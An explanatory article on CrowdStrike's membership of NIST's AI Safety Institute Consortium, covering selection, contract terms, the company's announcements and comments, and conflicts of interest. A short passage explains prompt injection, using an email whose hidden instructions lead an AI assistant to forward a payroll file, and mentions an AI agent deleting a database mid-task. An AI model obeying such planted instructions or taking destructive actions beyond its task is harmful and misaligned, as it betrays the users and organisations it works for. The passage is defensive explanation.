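# CrowdStrike's membership of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

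## What the consortium was and how CrowdStrike came to be listed

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a research group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up in the winter of 2023–2024 to find better ways of testing AI systems. NIST included CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company from Austin, Texas, in its list of the consortium's "inaugural cohort," dated February 7, 2024. CrowdStrike announced its membership the next day. NIST still listed the company in October 2026, by which time the consortium had a new name and a different purpose.

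NIST is the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It is not a regulator, and organisations do not have to follow most of what it publishes on AI. Its main AI work before the consortium was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which NIST (2023) describes as a voluntary resource to help organisations manage the risks of their AI systems.

CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity software and services. Its main product, Falcon, runs a small program, or agent, on each of a customer's machines. The agents send data to CrowdStrike's cloud, where software looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2026), a submission to NIST on another matter, also lists threat intelligence, hunting for intruders, incident response and managed security services among its lines of work. CrowdStrike reported that subscriptions brought in $1.24 billion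 of its $1.31 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. It joined the consortium as a security company that uses AI in its products, not as a developer of the large general-purpose models that NIST was most concerned with.

### The order, the institute and the consortium

The consortium goes back to Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days (until late July 2024) to complete several tasks. NIST was to write a companion to its Risk Management Framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and a companion to its guidance on secure software development. It was to start work on benchmarks for what AI systems can do, especially where they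 could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave, and help provide environments for such tests.

A security vendor had an obvious reason to be interested. The order uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. One of its three examples is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The order was in force when CrowdStrike joined. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

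NIST could hardly do the work alone. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* described the agency as underfunded, with about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion for all its activities. In January 2024 a group of senators was still asking for $10 million to start the new AI work. NIST had written the previous November that it would "rely heavily" on industry and other outsiders to carry out the order.

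This led to a government office, the AI Safety Institute, and a group of outside organisations alongside it. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute on November 1, 2023, in a press release titled *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It promised a body within NIST that would evaluate the most advanced AI models, help develop standards for testing them and give researchers places to test. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, identified Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's chief executive and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer in her remarks for NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*.

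The consortium was the group of outside organisations that signed research contracts with NIST while keeping their own staff and business. It is easy to confuse with the institute, partly because of the names and partly because of how officials spoke of them. NIST announced that the consortium would be "housed under" the institute, and Locascio called it a "critical pillar" of the institute. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* confuses the two. It defines the institute as a joint public and private research group, which is what the consortium was. CrowdStrike belonged to the consortium and was never part of the institute.

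On August 29, 2024, the institute also announced separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both companies had been on the consortium's list since February but still needed separate agreements for this work. CrowdStrike was a party to neither agreement, so its consortium membership does not imply a role in testing unreleased models.

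### How NIST chose the members

NIST started recruitment on November 2, 2023 with *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NIST gave the purpose there as "a new measurement science" for AI. Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something reliably. Its methods are long established for length and temperature, but in 2023 there was little agreement on what to measure to find out how much a language model would help a burglar or a hacker, and even less on how to measure it.

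The notice lists nine tasks for the consortium. Most involve guidance on developing AI safely, evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, red-teaming, authenticating digital content, and the skills that people who work with AI need. NIST also wanted testing environments and some study of how people make sense of AI. It looked for expertise in areas including red-teaming, AI metrology, fairness, psychometrics and economic analysis. An organisation could also offer models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, or rooms for workshops and visiting researchers.

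To apply, an organisation sent a letter of interest with an address, a contact person and answers to three questions:

1. What role or roles would it play in the consortium?
2. What specific expertise would it bring?
3. Which products, services, data or other technical capabilities would it use in the consortium's activities?

NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters. It would select participants on a "first come, first served" basis from those who had sent complete letters. Those selected would then sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation.

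On November 17 the Commerce Department held a workshop for interested organisations. The opening speaker promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent" (NIST, 2023). NIST had first asked for letters by December 2 but kept accepting them into the new year. By January 15, 2024 it had more than 600, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The first membership list, three weeks later, had more than 200 members.

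Those two figures are not enough to show that NIST accepted only one in three applicants or that competition was stiff. NIST did not publish its reasons for leaving anyone out, and it told organisations with a letter on file that they were still eligible and would hear whether it had selected or declined them. Some of the 400 or so left out may have sent incomplete letters or not yet signed the contract. The consortium also kept growing, and by the first anniversary of the executive order the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members.

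NIST did use some judgement. It wanted members who together covered the capabilities the work needed, and it marked a few names on the first list as provisional. A place on the list is therefore some evidence that NIST thought an applicant had relevant expertise, but very weak evidence of anything more. The notice describes no product tests, scoring or comparison of applicants. The list includes Northrop Grumman, Deere & Company, the New York Public Library, Queer in AI and the Free Software Foundation, which are unlikely to have all been chosen for the same achievement. Membership was not an award or a certification. NIST later made this explicit in the wording it prescribes for members' public statements, which includes the line that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used" (*AI Consortium FAQs*).

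### What CrowdStrike announced

CrowdStrike (2024) headlined its press release "CrowdStrike Named a Founding Member", which could suggest that it had been given a special title. NIST founded the consortium and used the phrase "inaugural cohort" for all of the more than 200 organisations on its list. "Founding member" is fair if it means a member from the start, but it applies equally to all of them. CivAI (2024), a small nonprofit that prepares state and local governments for AI security risks, announced its "founding membership" on the same day as CrowdStrike. The University of Southern California stayed closer to NIST's wording with "inaugural member", in USC Viterbi's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* (2024).

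The line under the headline is further from NIST's notice. In it, CrowdStrike wrote that the group "will advocate for responsible and trustworthy AI", but none of the nine tasks in the notice is advocacy. The body of the release is closer to the notice and in one place nearly copies it. NIST had written of "proven, scalable, and interoperable measurements and methodologies", and CrowdStrike wrote that its knowledge of AI would help the consortium develop "proven, scalable and interoperable methodologies". CrowdStrike left out "measurements", and the release contains nothing about measuring, evaluating or red-teaming AI systems.

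CrowdStrike stressed responsible AI and privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the outset. In a section devoted to the two, the company pointed to its recent testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, probably given by its policy director, Robert Sheldon, at the *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023) hearing that October. It argued that AI tools greatly outperform older security technology, but that AI without privacy by design can create risks for a business. It then presented private and protected data as the purpose of the consortium's overarching goal. This is a narrow reading, since privacy-preserving machine learning appears in only two of the nine tasks in NIST's notice, and both tasks also cover other subjects.

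The company quoted only Drew Bagley, its vice president and counsel for privacy and cyber policy, whose job may explain the emphasis. He began with CrowdStrike's standing as a supplier to the federal government and with Falcon, which he credited with setting the industry's standard for using AI against breaches. He then called AI "a cybersecurity enabler" that also brings new risks. He mentioned the consortium only in the last of his five sentences, saying that CrowdStrike intended to help organisations and agencies "embrace privacy-by-design and responsible AI technology" so that they could see more of what happens in their networks and better protect their data. That is a reasonable aim for a security company, but it concerns what customers should adopt, and Bagley did not say what CrowdStrike would do with NIST.

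Much of the rest of the release describes products. Its second paragraph introduces Falcon and Charlotte AI, a generative AI "analyst" for Falcon users that CrowdStrike (2023) had unveiled the previous May. The closing paragraphs about the company mention Falcon again, as is normal in a corporate press release. CrowdStrike (2024) announced that Charlotte AI went on general sale on February 20, 2024, twelve days after the consortium news. NIST decided when to publish the list, so it would be unfair to infer from this timing that the company joined in order to advertise. The release has far more detail on what CrowdStrike sells than on its part in the consortium, for which it names no researcher, dataset or task.

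CrowdStrike was also one of several security organisations on the 2024 list, and some of the others announced their membership differently. Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, used text that appears almost word for word in other members' announcements and presumably came from a common template. The text describes members as joining a Commerce Department initiative and includes a statement by the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on setting safety standards while protecting innovation. OWASP (2024), a software security nonprofit, opened with the same text and entered two projects, its AI Exchange and its Top 10 list of risks in applications that use language models. The AI security firm HiddenLayer (2024) took part through a coalition under OpenPolicy, so NIST's list includes OpenPolicy but not HiddenLayer. Robust Intelligence (2024), which specialises entirely in securing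 AI systems, also used the template but added a paragraph saying that it had co-authored NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, helped to found MITRE ATLAS and contributed regularly to OWASP's work. CrowdStrike's release has no equivalent of this paragraph, which is much closer to what NIST had asked for in the letters of interest.

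## What members agreed to do

In December 2023 NIST published a template with the standard terms of the members' CRADA. No public copy of CrowdStrike's signed agreement has been found. Unlike the template, it should name the staff taking part and describe what the company would contribute. It could differ in other ways, although NIST had good reason to keep the contracts alike because it had to sign up more than 200 members in a short time.

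CrowdStrike almost certainly signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST allowed a different agreement only for bodies that cannot legally enter into a CRADA, and private companies normally can. NIST (2024) also labels a few members, such as the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, as provisional without explaining why. An unsigned agreement is one plausible reason, and CrowdStrike's entry has no such label.

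The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets the general rules for these contracts. A federal laboratory may provide its partners with staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but not money. The partners may provide any of these things as well as money. The University of Maryland's *UMD TRAILS Joins Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* described the university's CRADA as allowing a "seamless transfer of funding" and other resources between the university and the federal government, but the law allows funding to go only from the university to the government. A CRADA is also, by definition, not a procurement contract, so CrowdStrike sold nothing to NIST by joining.

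### Money and work

Members pay $1,000 a year. The term in the template ends on January 15, 2029, so a company that signed in February 2024 and stayed to the end would make five payments, totaling $5,000, if they were due on signing and on each anniversary. If NIST charged by calendar year, there might be a sixth payment for the first two weeks of 2029. CrowdStrike's revenue in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 averaged about $5,000 every 30 seconds.

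NIST could not have run the consortium on membership fees. If all of the roughly 280 members had paid, the fees would have raised about $280,000 a year, a small fraction of the $10 million that senators had sought.

The more serious commitment is staff time. NIST requires each member to make an "intellectual contribution" and expects it to join at least one working group, so an organisation cannot be listed just by paying. *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* gives some idea of how a member might meet these terms. It names the computer scientist KC Santosh as the University of South Dakota's principal investigator, who leads its part of the research, and lists four areas in which he would work. Santosh said that the university would use its AI models, risk assessment tools and proprietary algorithms. CrowdStrike has not published comparable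 details.

Members do this work on a "reasonable efforts" basis. In contracts, that usually means a party has to make a proper attempt but does not break the agreement if the attempt fails. This suits research, where nobody can promise that a new test will work, but it makes the duty hard to enforce. A member that sends one person to occasional meetings could argue that this was reasonable for an organisation of its kind.

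NIST keeps the final authority, so members cannot outvote it. Either NIST or a member can end that member's participation on 30 days' notice. NIST needs a member's signature to amend the contract, so it had to ask existing members to sign an amendment when it changed the consortium's purpose (NIST, 2026).

### Information, inventions and results

Security companies risk a good deal by sharing information, because their data may show how they detect attacks or which customers have suffered one. Under the template, NIST and the members must protect proprietary information that a member brings to the work. Federal law also forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that a partner provides under a CRADA. Neither protection covered the letters of interest NIST had collected, so a careful company would have withheld the details until it had a contract.

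Under the template, members keep ownership of what they bring to the consortium but dedicate any new inventions to the public domain. Nobody can then own those inventions or charge others for using them.

That is a concession, because partners in a CRADA usually get more. The law entitles a company to keep an invention made solely by its employees, normally in return for giving the government a free licence. If a laboratory employee helped make the invention, the laboratory must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. When there are several partners, the laboratory has to offer them rights that together amount to such a licence. The public-domain rule meant that NIST did not have to divide one exclusive licence among 200 members, many of them competitors, which would probably have been very difficult.

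Members also agree not to disclose results before NIST publishes the collective results. Without this rule, a company whose product did well on a new test could advertise its score before anyone had checked whether the test measured anything useful. But members have to wait for NIST even if they think a finding is urgent.

The rule also fits awkwardly with NIST's promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". A group can keep drafts private and still publish its agendas and minutes, but the journalist Todd Feathers had to request those under the Freedom of Information Act. His request of April 15, 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024), covered the consortium, its steering committee and its working groups. NIST later sent him a first set of documents.

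### Tests of particular models

In clause 4.6, which matters more to CrowdStrike than to most members, NIST excludes from the consortium's work any testing of specific models that may raise national security concerns.

Testing whether a new model can break into a company's network is among the most useful work a security company could help with, and among the most likely to fall under this exclusion. Members can still work on the method, for example by discussing how to build a practice network, how many attempts to give the model, and how much human help to allow before a break-in no longer counts as the model's own. To use the method on a particular model with dangerous abilities, NIST needs another arrangement, such as the agreements it announced with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

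The exclusion makes sense for a group of this size. If a test showed that a model could write working attacks on the software in power stations, NIST would hardly want to share the details with 200 organisations. But the word "may" makes the exclusion broad, because NIST does not have to show that a test would harm national security.

Members' work on chemical and biological risks shows how much they could do without such tests. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members reported in December 2024 on better ways to evaluate whether someone could misuse a model in these fields, covering how to assess a model's capabilities, describe the threat and design the evaluation. This work is about methods, and a security company could do the same for cyberattacks.

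### An example: a private test set and a new method

A security vendor might, for example, have 500 test problems that it wrote after investigating real break-ins. Each problem describes a computer network and asks an AI system to find the way in. The vendor has never published them, because developers could then train their models on the answers and high scores would no longer show skill. It could lend the set to the consortium. Its engineers could also join a working group and design a new scoring method with NIST staff and two other members. Instead of counting only complete break-ins, as the old method did, the new one would give credit for each stage of an attack and subtract what a beginner could have done with a search engine.

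The test set still belongs to the vendor, since it existed before the project and the vendor only lent it. If the vendor has identified the test problems as proprietary, NIST and the other members have to protect them. The vendor may publish the problems at any time, although doing so would spoil the test.

The vendor developed the new scoring method with others under the agreement, so any part of it that counts as an invention goes into the public domain. The vendor cannot patent that part, and any rival can use it for free, even one that did not contribute. Because the method is a result of the joint work, the vendor also cannot describe it in a paper or sales brochure until NIST publishes the collective results. After that, anyone may write about what NIST has published, but the 500 problems remain private unless the vendor releases them.

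The group then tries the method on a few older models that anyone can download. Those scores are also results, so the same wait applies, and it could be long for some of the material. Federal law allows an agency to withhold certain research results for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from a company. NIST might use that power for details that would help a developer cheat on the test.

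Ownership could still cause trouble if the group writes 100 new problems in the style of the original 500 and the vendor regards them as part of its set. They are more naturally a joint result, but they are probably not an "invention", so the public-domain rule may not settle who owns them. The vendor would do well to agree on this beforehand. There could also be trouble if NIST wants to try the method on an unreleased model that may be very good at cyberattacks. Clause 4.6 would probably put that test outside the consortium, and the vendor might never learn how the model scored on its own problems.

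### What members did not promise

All of these duties concern the joint research. CrowdStrike did not agree to meet a safety standard for Falcon or Charlotte AI, or to let NIST audit them. It also accepted no limit on what it could build or sell, so releasing a badly tested AI product would not breach the agreement.

A safety commitment is a different kind of promise, and the White House had obtained some the year before. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments by 15 leading AI companies. The companies said they would make sure their products were safe before release, secure their models and systems, and earn the public's trust. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The commitments were voluntary and some were vague, but they concerned the companies' own conduct, so an outsider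 could look at what a company released and consider whether it had kept its word.

The research agreement gives an outsider much less to check. CrowdStrike had to pay, contribute and follow the rules on information. Even complete knowledge of its products' safety would not show whether it had met these duties, and an excellent contribution to the consortium would not be evidence that Charlotte AI is safe. The White House commitments would not have covered CrowdStrike's products either, because they applied only to generative models more powerful than the best then available, which CrowdStrike did not make.

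### Using NIST's name

NIST foresaw that members would want to advertise. It restricted the use of its name in clause 7.4, and in clause 7.5 it supplied a short public statement that members could use without further approval. The statement includes a warning that NIST neither evaluates nor endorses products through the consortium. NIST has nearly the same warning in the standard agreement for its cybersecurity centre, so the warning was not a response to anything AI companies had done.

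CrowdStrike's release of February 8, 2024 left out both the approved statement and the warning. Bagley's praise of Falcon for setting the industry's standard was poorly worded for a release about working with the national standards agency, because a hurried reader could take it to mean that NIST had approved the product. The warning is meant to prevent that misunderstanding.

This does not prove that CrowdStrike broke the agreement. A member could presumably ask NIST to approve other wording, and the public record does not show whether CrowdStrike asked or what NIST replied. Other members also went beyond the approved text. NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* has an illustration of NeMo Guardrails, the company's own software for controlling chatbots. HiddenLayer called itself "the leading security provider"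 for AI models in the first sentence of its announcement. NIST did not publicly object to any of these. It became much stricter in 2026, when it told members to make no public statements beyond the set wording.

### Cheap publicity or a workable arrangement

For $1,000 a year and some staff time, a company could put its name beside NIST's in a press release, and outsiders could not tell how much work it did. In OODA Loop's *Will The AI Safety Institute*, Daniel Pereira, research director at the consultancy OODA, was encouraged by the range of members but could not say whether having more than 200 would help or hinder the work. He thought their self-interest could pull it in many directions.

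Officials responded to such worries by pointing out that they needed the companies. At the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry", according to PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety*. Jacob Taylor, a NIST adviser whom the template names as a principal investigator, argued in NIST's call for members that the institute had to be "highly interactive" because the technology was emerging so quickly. Laurie Locascio went further at the December 2024 meeting and praised members for "selflessly working with one another". That was generous to companies that had used the launch to promote their products, though their work could still be useful if they acted partly out of self-interest.

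The better defence of the light terms is practical. If each of the first 200 members had needed to settle ownership and secrecy with every other, they would have had to negotiate 19,900 separate agreements. NIST used one standard contract instead. If it had also asked for audits or safety guarantees, it would have needed inspectors, and it is not a regulator. Many members had no AI product to audit, so terms strict enough to restrain a large AI company would have made little sense for them. One such member, the Federation of American Scientists, is a policy research group. Its chief executive, Dan Correa, said it joined to "help shape frameworks" for AI safety (FAS, 2024).

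This defence is convincing about the missing product promises but weaker on free-riding. The demanding parts of the agreement, which concern giving away inventions and waiting to publish results, affect only the members who do the work. For a member that wants just the publicity, the only obstacles are the required contribution and the expected place in a working group, and outsiders cannot see whether a member has met either.

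NIST could have fixed much of that, without making the terms more demanding, by publishing one line per member on who was taking part and what they had offered. This would have revealed no trade secrets, and the University of South Dakota published that much on its own website. NIST did publish some news of the joint work, such as the reports at the December 2024 meeting. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made its work difficult to follow.

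## What a cybersecurity company could contribute, and what is on record

People use "AI security" for three kinds of work, and a company can be excellent at one while doing neither of the others.

It can mean using AI to defend computers. Software that has learned how an accountant's laptop normally behaves might detect it copying passwords at three in the morning and disconnect it from the network. It can also mean protecting AI systems from attack. If a company's AI assistant reads incoming email, an attacker can send a message with hidden instructions to forward the payroll file. Defending against this attack, known as prompt injection, means stopping the assistant from following those instructions. Finally, it can mean preventing harm done by or with AI systems that nobody has tampered with. A model might help someone write malware or grow a pathogen, or an AI agent might delete a database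 while carrying out a harmless task.

NIST made a similar division in December 2025 in its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks that come with AI. Its three focus areas are Secure, Defend and Thwart. Thwart covers only cyberattacks that use AI, so it is narrower than preventing harm in general, which also covers pathogens and accidents.

In 2024 CrowdStrike talked mostly about using AI to defend computers, which was also its main business. The company wrote in *DOJ AI EO Comments* (2024) that AI is the best tool for catching attacks that use no malware or that exploit unknown flaws, because it can react to suspicious behaviour rather than look for a known signature. It had used AI this way for ten years, on tens of millions of machines. Its press release on joining the consortium had the same emphasis, with one clause on attackers who use AI and nothing on protecting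 models from attack. The release's other theme was privacy by design, which is somewhat relevant to preventing harm because an AI tool can leak personal data.

NIST founded the consortium mainly to study how to prevent harm and, to a lesser extent, how to protect AI systems. CrowdStrike's knowledge of intruders was probably the most useful thing it had to offer. Catching intruders with AI teaches a company a lot about them, but not how to test a chatbot.

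### The five working groups

At its workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed four working groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, the evaluation of AI capabilities, and society and technology. NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* has red-teaming as one topic within the evaluation group. By February 2024 NIST had dropped society and technology, given red-teaming a group of its own and added a group for safety and security. Both additions suited a security company. Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* gives the final list, with NIST's numbers:

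1. Risk Management for Generative AI: how organisations should manage the risks of using or building it.
2. Synthetic Content: how to label, detect and authenticate media made with AI, including deepfakes.
3. Capability Evaluations: how to measure what a model can do.
4. Red-Teaming: how to attack an AI system in order to test it.
5. Safety & Security: the least clearly defined of the five. NIST later called the subject "model safety and security", which suggests both protecting models and limiting their misuse.

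Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes the groups' job as helping NIST with its work under the 2023 executive order. In *AI Innovation Lab*, Tabassi (2024) told a NIST advisory committee that the groups would "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order.

No public source names the group or groups that CrowdStrike joined, so what follows is inference from the company's experience.

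Capability Evaluations looks like the best fit. CrowdStrike sells threat intelligence (research on who attacks and how) and incident response (investigating break-ins and removing intruders). People who do this work know where attackers lose time. Suppose a test shows that a model writes very convincing scam emails. If responders know that most intruders get in easily but struggle to move from the first computer to the one with the valuable data, the email score matters less than it seems, and the group should test whether the model helps with the later stage. Without such advice, researchers may choose tasks because they are easy to score. Whenever clause 4.6 ruled out testing a particular model, CrowdStrike would have had to limit its advice to methods.

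Safety & Security is also plausible. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the institute, has a separate appendix on cyber misuse, and a company that tracks criminals could help developers decide which kinds of misuse to worry about. Red-Teaming is a weaker match than its name suggests, because breaking into a company's network takes different skills from getting a chatbot to break its rules. CrowdStrike did have its own generative AI product, Charlotte AI, so it could have contributed to that group and the one on generative AI risks as a company with a system to protect. It had little obvious connection with Synthetic Content.

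Some other members were more specific about their contributions. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works largely for the US government, announced that it would start with the Capability Evaluations, Red-Teaming and Safety & Security groups. The LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects, reported that people from its communities had joined all five groups. OpenSSF (2024), which works on the security of open-source software, offered expertise in securing software supply chains, the chains of components from which developers build programs, but did not commit to a numbered group. CrowdStrike could presumably have been as specific in 2024, but under the wording that NIST prescribed in 2026, it would now need NIST's clearance.

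### What the consortium had produced by December 2024

The members first met in person at the University of Maryland in December 2024, ten months after the launch. NIST dates the meeting to Saturday, December 7, but Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*, gives Tuesday, December 3, which seems more likely for a working meeting. Only members could attend, either in person or online.

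According to NIST, members presented work on three subjects. The first was findings on a voluntary reporting template that organisations could use to share how they manage the risks of generative AI. It was meant to accompany NIST's Generative AI Profile, the companion guide that the executive order had required. The second was methods for evaluating chemical and biological misuse. The third was safeguards against deliberate misuse of models "deployed as a service", which customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

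These sound like progress reports. NIST wrote of "key findings" on the template, "key takeaways" on chemistry and biology, and "challenges and next steps" on safeguards, but linked to no finished document for any of them. That is a modest result for more than 290 organisations, although ten months is not long to develop new measurement methods. The work on safeguards is closest to what a security company does. NIST mentioned no work on evaluating cyberattack skills, but it introduced the three subjects as examples, so there may have been some.

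NIST did not credit CrowdStrike or any other member by name for any of this work, so the omission is not evidence that CrowdStrike did not contribute. The February 2024 membership list includes the company but has no column for working groups, staff or contributions. BABL AI, a small firm that audits AI systems, named the consultant it sent to the plenary, but CrowdStrike has not published anything similar.

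When FedScoop pointed out the missing records in 2026, it also wrote that it had been "unclear what the organization has been doing" since 2024. This is a little harsh, because NIST did publish its account of the plenary. But three presentation topics are not a record of a year's work, and they don't show which members did it.

### What CrowdStrike asked NIST for in public

CrowdStrike's comments to NIST are much better documented than its consortium work. Federal agencies often ask the public for advice, and anyone may reply, so CrowdStrike could have sent the same comments without joining the consortium. Members must keep consortium results to themselves until NIST publishes them, whereas NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* warned that the agency would post every relevant comment "without change or redaction". The comments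 show what CrowdStrike wanted from NIST, but not what it did in a working group.

Six days before announcing its membership, CrowdStrike replied to a request for advice on the executive order in *NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024). It answered two questions. In its answer on managing the risks of generative AI, it described the benefits of Charlotte AI, asked NIST to include "positive use cases" in its new guidance, and recommended that agencies use generative AI trained on sound data, "like Charlotte".

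The other question was how NIST should build benchmarks for harmful capabilities, including the ability to help attackers find and exploit software flaws. CrowdStrike had more relevant experience here than most of the organisations that might reply. It made the useful observation that AI might give unskilled attackers the abilities of a state in some contexts, but did not yet seem to make skilled attackers more dangerous. It then argued that new regulation should not stifle innovation and should address uses of AI instead of the technology itself. It did not propose a benchmark, a test task or a scoring method. CrowdStrike noted that NIST would handle its own cybersecurity assignments separately, which may be why the company kept the reply to a few pages.

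CrowdStrike's comments of January 30, 2026 on the draft Cyber AI Profile are far more detailed. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2026), CrowdStrike asked NIST to tell organisations to work on the Secure, Defend and Thwart areas together, because those that choose only one or two will have blind spots. It asked NIST to assign Priority 1 to seven items in some or all of these areas, including threat intelligence, identity checks for AI agents and continuous monitoring. It also asked NIST to recommend "AI Detection and Response" (AIDR) throughout the guidance, its term for tools that monitor AI systems, restrict what they do and find "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without their employer's approval.

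That January the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, asked for advice on securing AI agents. CrowdStrike replied on March 9, the last day for comments, with *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The company again recommended AIDR, along with tying each agent to the person who created it, watching for unusual behaviour and checking all access requests, even those from inside the network. It asked for flexible guidance because attackers adapt and fixed technical requirements soon go out of date.

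Several of these requests were common. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists agent identity and monitoring among the points that respondents made most often. Respondents also frequently asked for standard ways of evaluating agents. CrowdStrike did not, and it did not address CAISI's question about how to assess the security of a particular agent, which CAISI had marked as a priority. The company included figures from its own research, such as an average of 29 minutes for an intruder to spread beyond the first machine, but that figure describes intrusions in general, while CAISI was asking about weaknesses in AI agents.

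CrowdStrike came closer to sharing distinctive knowledge on April 2, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It reported that it had analysed more than 300,000 adversarial prompts and was tracking over 150 prompt injection techniques. It also pointed out that NIST's draft dealt with one person using one agent. Its suggestion to cover agents that assign themselves tasks or call on other agents is good advice regardless of who sells the security software.

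### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 CrowdStrike joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, another group with safety among its aims. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched the alliance to promote shared security tools and open models, which anyone can download and run. No government agency runs it. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the alliance also wants regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". In 2024 CrowdStrike predicted that the NIST consortium "will advocate" for responsible AI, a description that fits the alliance better.

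The announcement from CrowdStrike (2026) is also more informative than its release about the consortium. The company said it would share what it had learned about using open models for defence, and it described an experiment on finding software flaws, in which it gave the same class of AI models different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model can see, which tools it can use and how it checks its conclusions. The false-positive rate was close to 80% with a generic harness and about 20% with CrowdStrike's own. If those rates are shares of all the flaws reported, an engineer who checked 100 reports would find about 20 real flaws with the generic harness and 80 with CrowdStrike's.

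CrowdStrike did not say how many reports it checked or who judged them, and the result favors its own software. Even so, a group working on capability evaluations needs findings like this. If the harness makes that much difference, a tester who uses a poor one will underestimate what the model could do for a competent attacker. The public record does not show whether CrowdStrike shared this or any similar result with the consortium.

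### Attack data and products to sell

The case for including security vendors in such a group is that they see what happens on computers under real attack. CrowdStrike reported in 2024 that Falcon was processing over three trillion events a week from customers' machines. A university can attack a practice network, but it cannot easily learn what criminals did last month inside a hospital or a bank. AI developers see how people use their models, but usually not what happens afterwards on the victim's computers.

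Vendors have a conflict of interest because they also sell the remedies they recommend. In March 2026, less than two months after asking NIST to recommend AIDR throughout its guidance, CrowdStrike (2026) announced new Falcon features for finding AI agents, governing shadow AI and detecting threats as agents run. It had also told NIST that AIDR was actionable in a way that "a static inventory" of AI systems was not. That may well be true, but an organisation can draw up an inventory without buying a product.

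IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* raises a similar worry about AI developers. It warns that including AI companies in such work "might cause real or perceived industry capture" and suggests limiting them to observer status. A developer may want fewer controls on its models, while a security vendor gains when NIST recommends more controls of the kind it sells. The vendor has less reason to want a demanding test that its own product might fail. CrowdStrike's public comments fit this pattern, with many recommendations for tools and hardly anything on how to measure whether the tools work. But the company may simply have been writing about what it knows best.

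Limiting security vendors to observer status would be a poor solution, because NIST would lose much of the practical knowledge it wanted from them. It would do better to take their evidence and be careful about adopting their product categories. For example, NIST could advise organisations to know which AI agents they run and what each can access. A customer could follow that advice with Falcon, a competitor's product or, in a small office, a spreadsheet.

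## How the consortium changed in 2025 and 2026

CrowdStrike joined a consortium named after the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and the consortium on May 29, 2026.

| Date | Government office | Group of outside organisations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Safety Institute Consortium |
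| May 29, 2026 | CAISI | NIST AI Consortium |
| By November 24, 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST AI Consortium |

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

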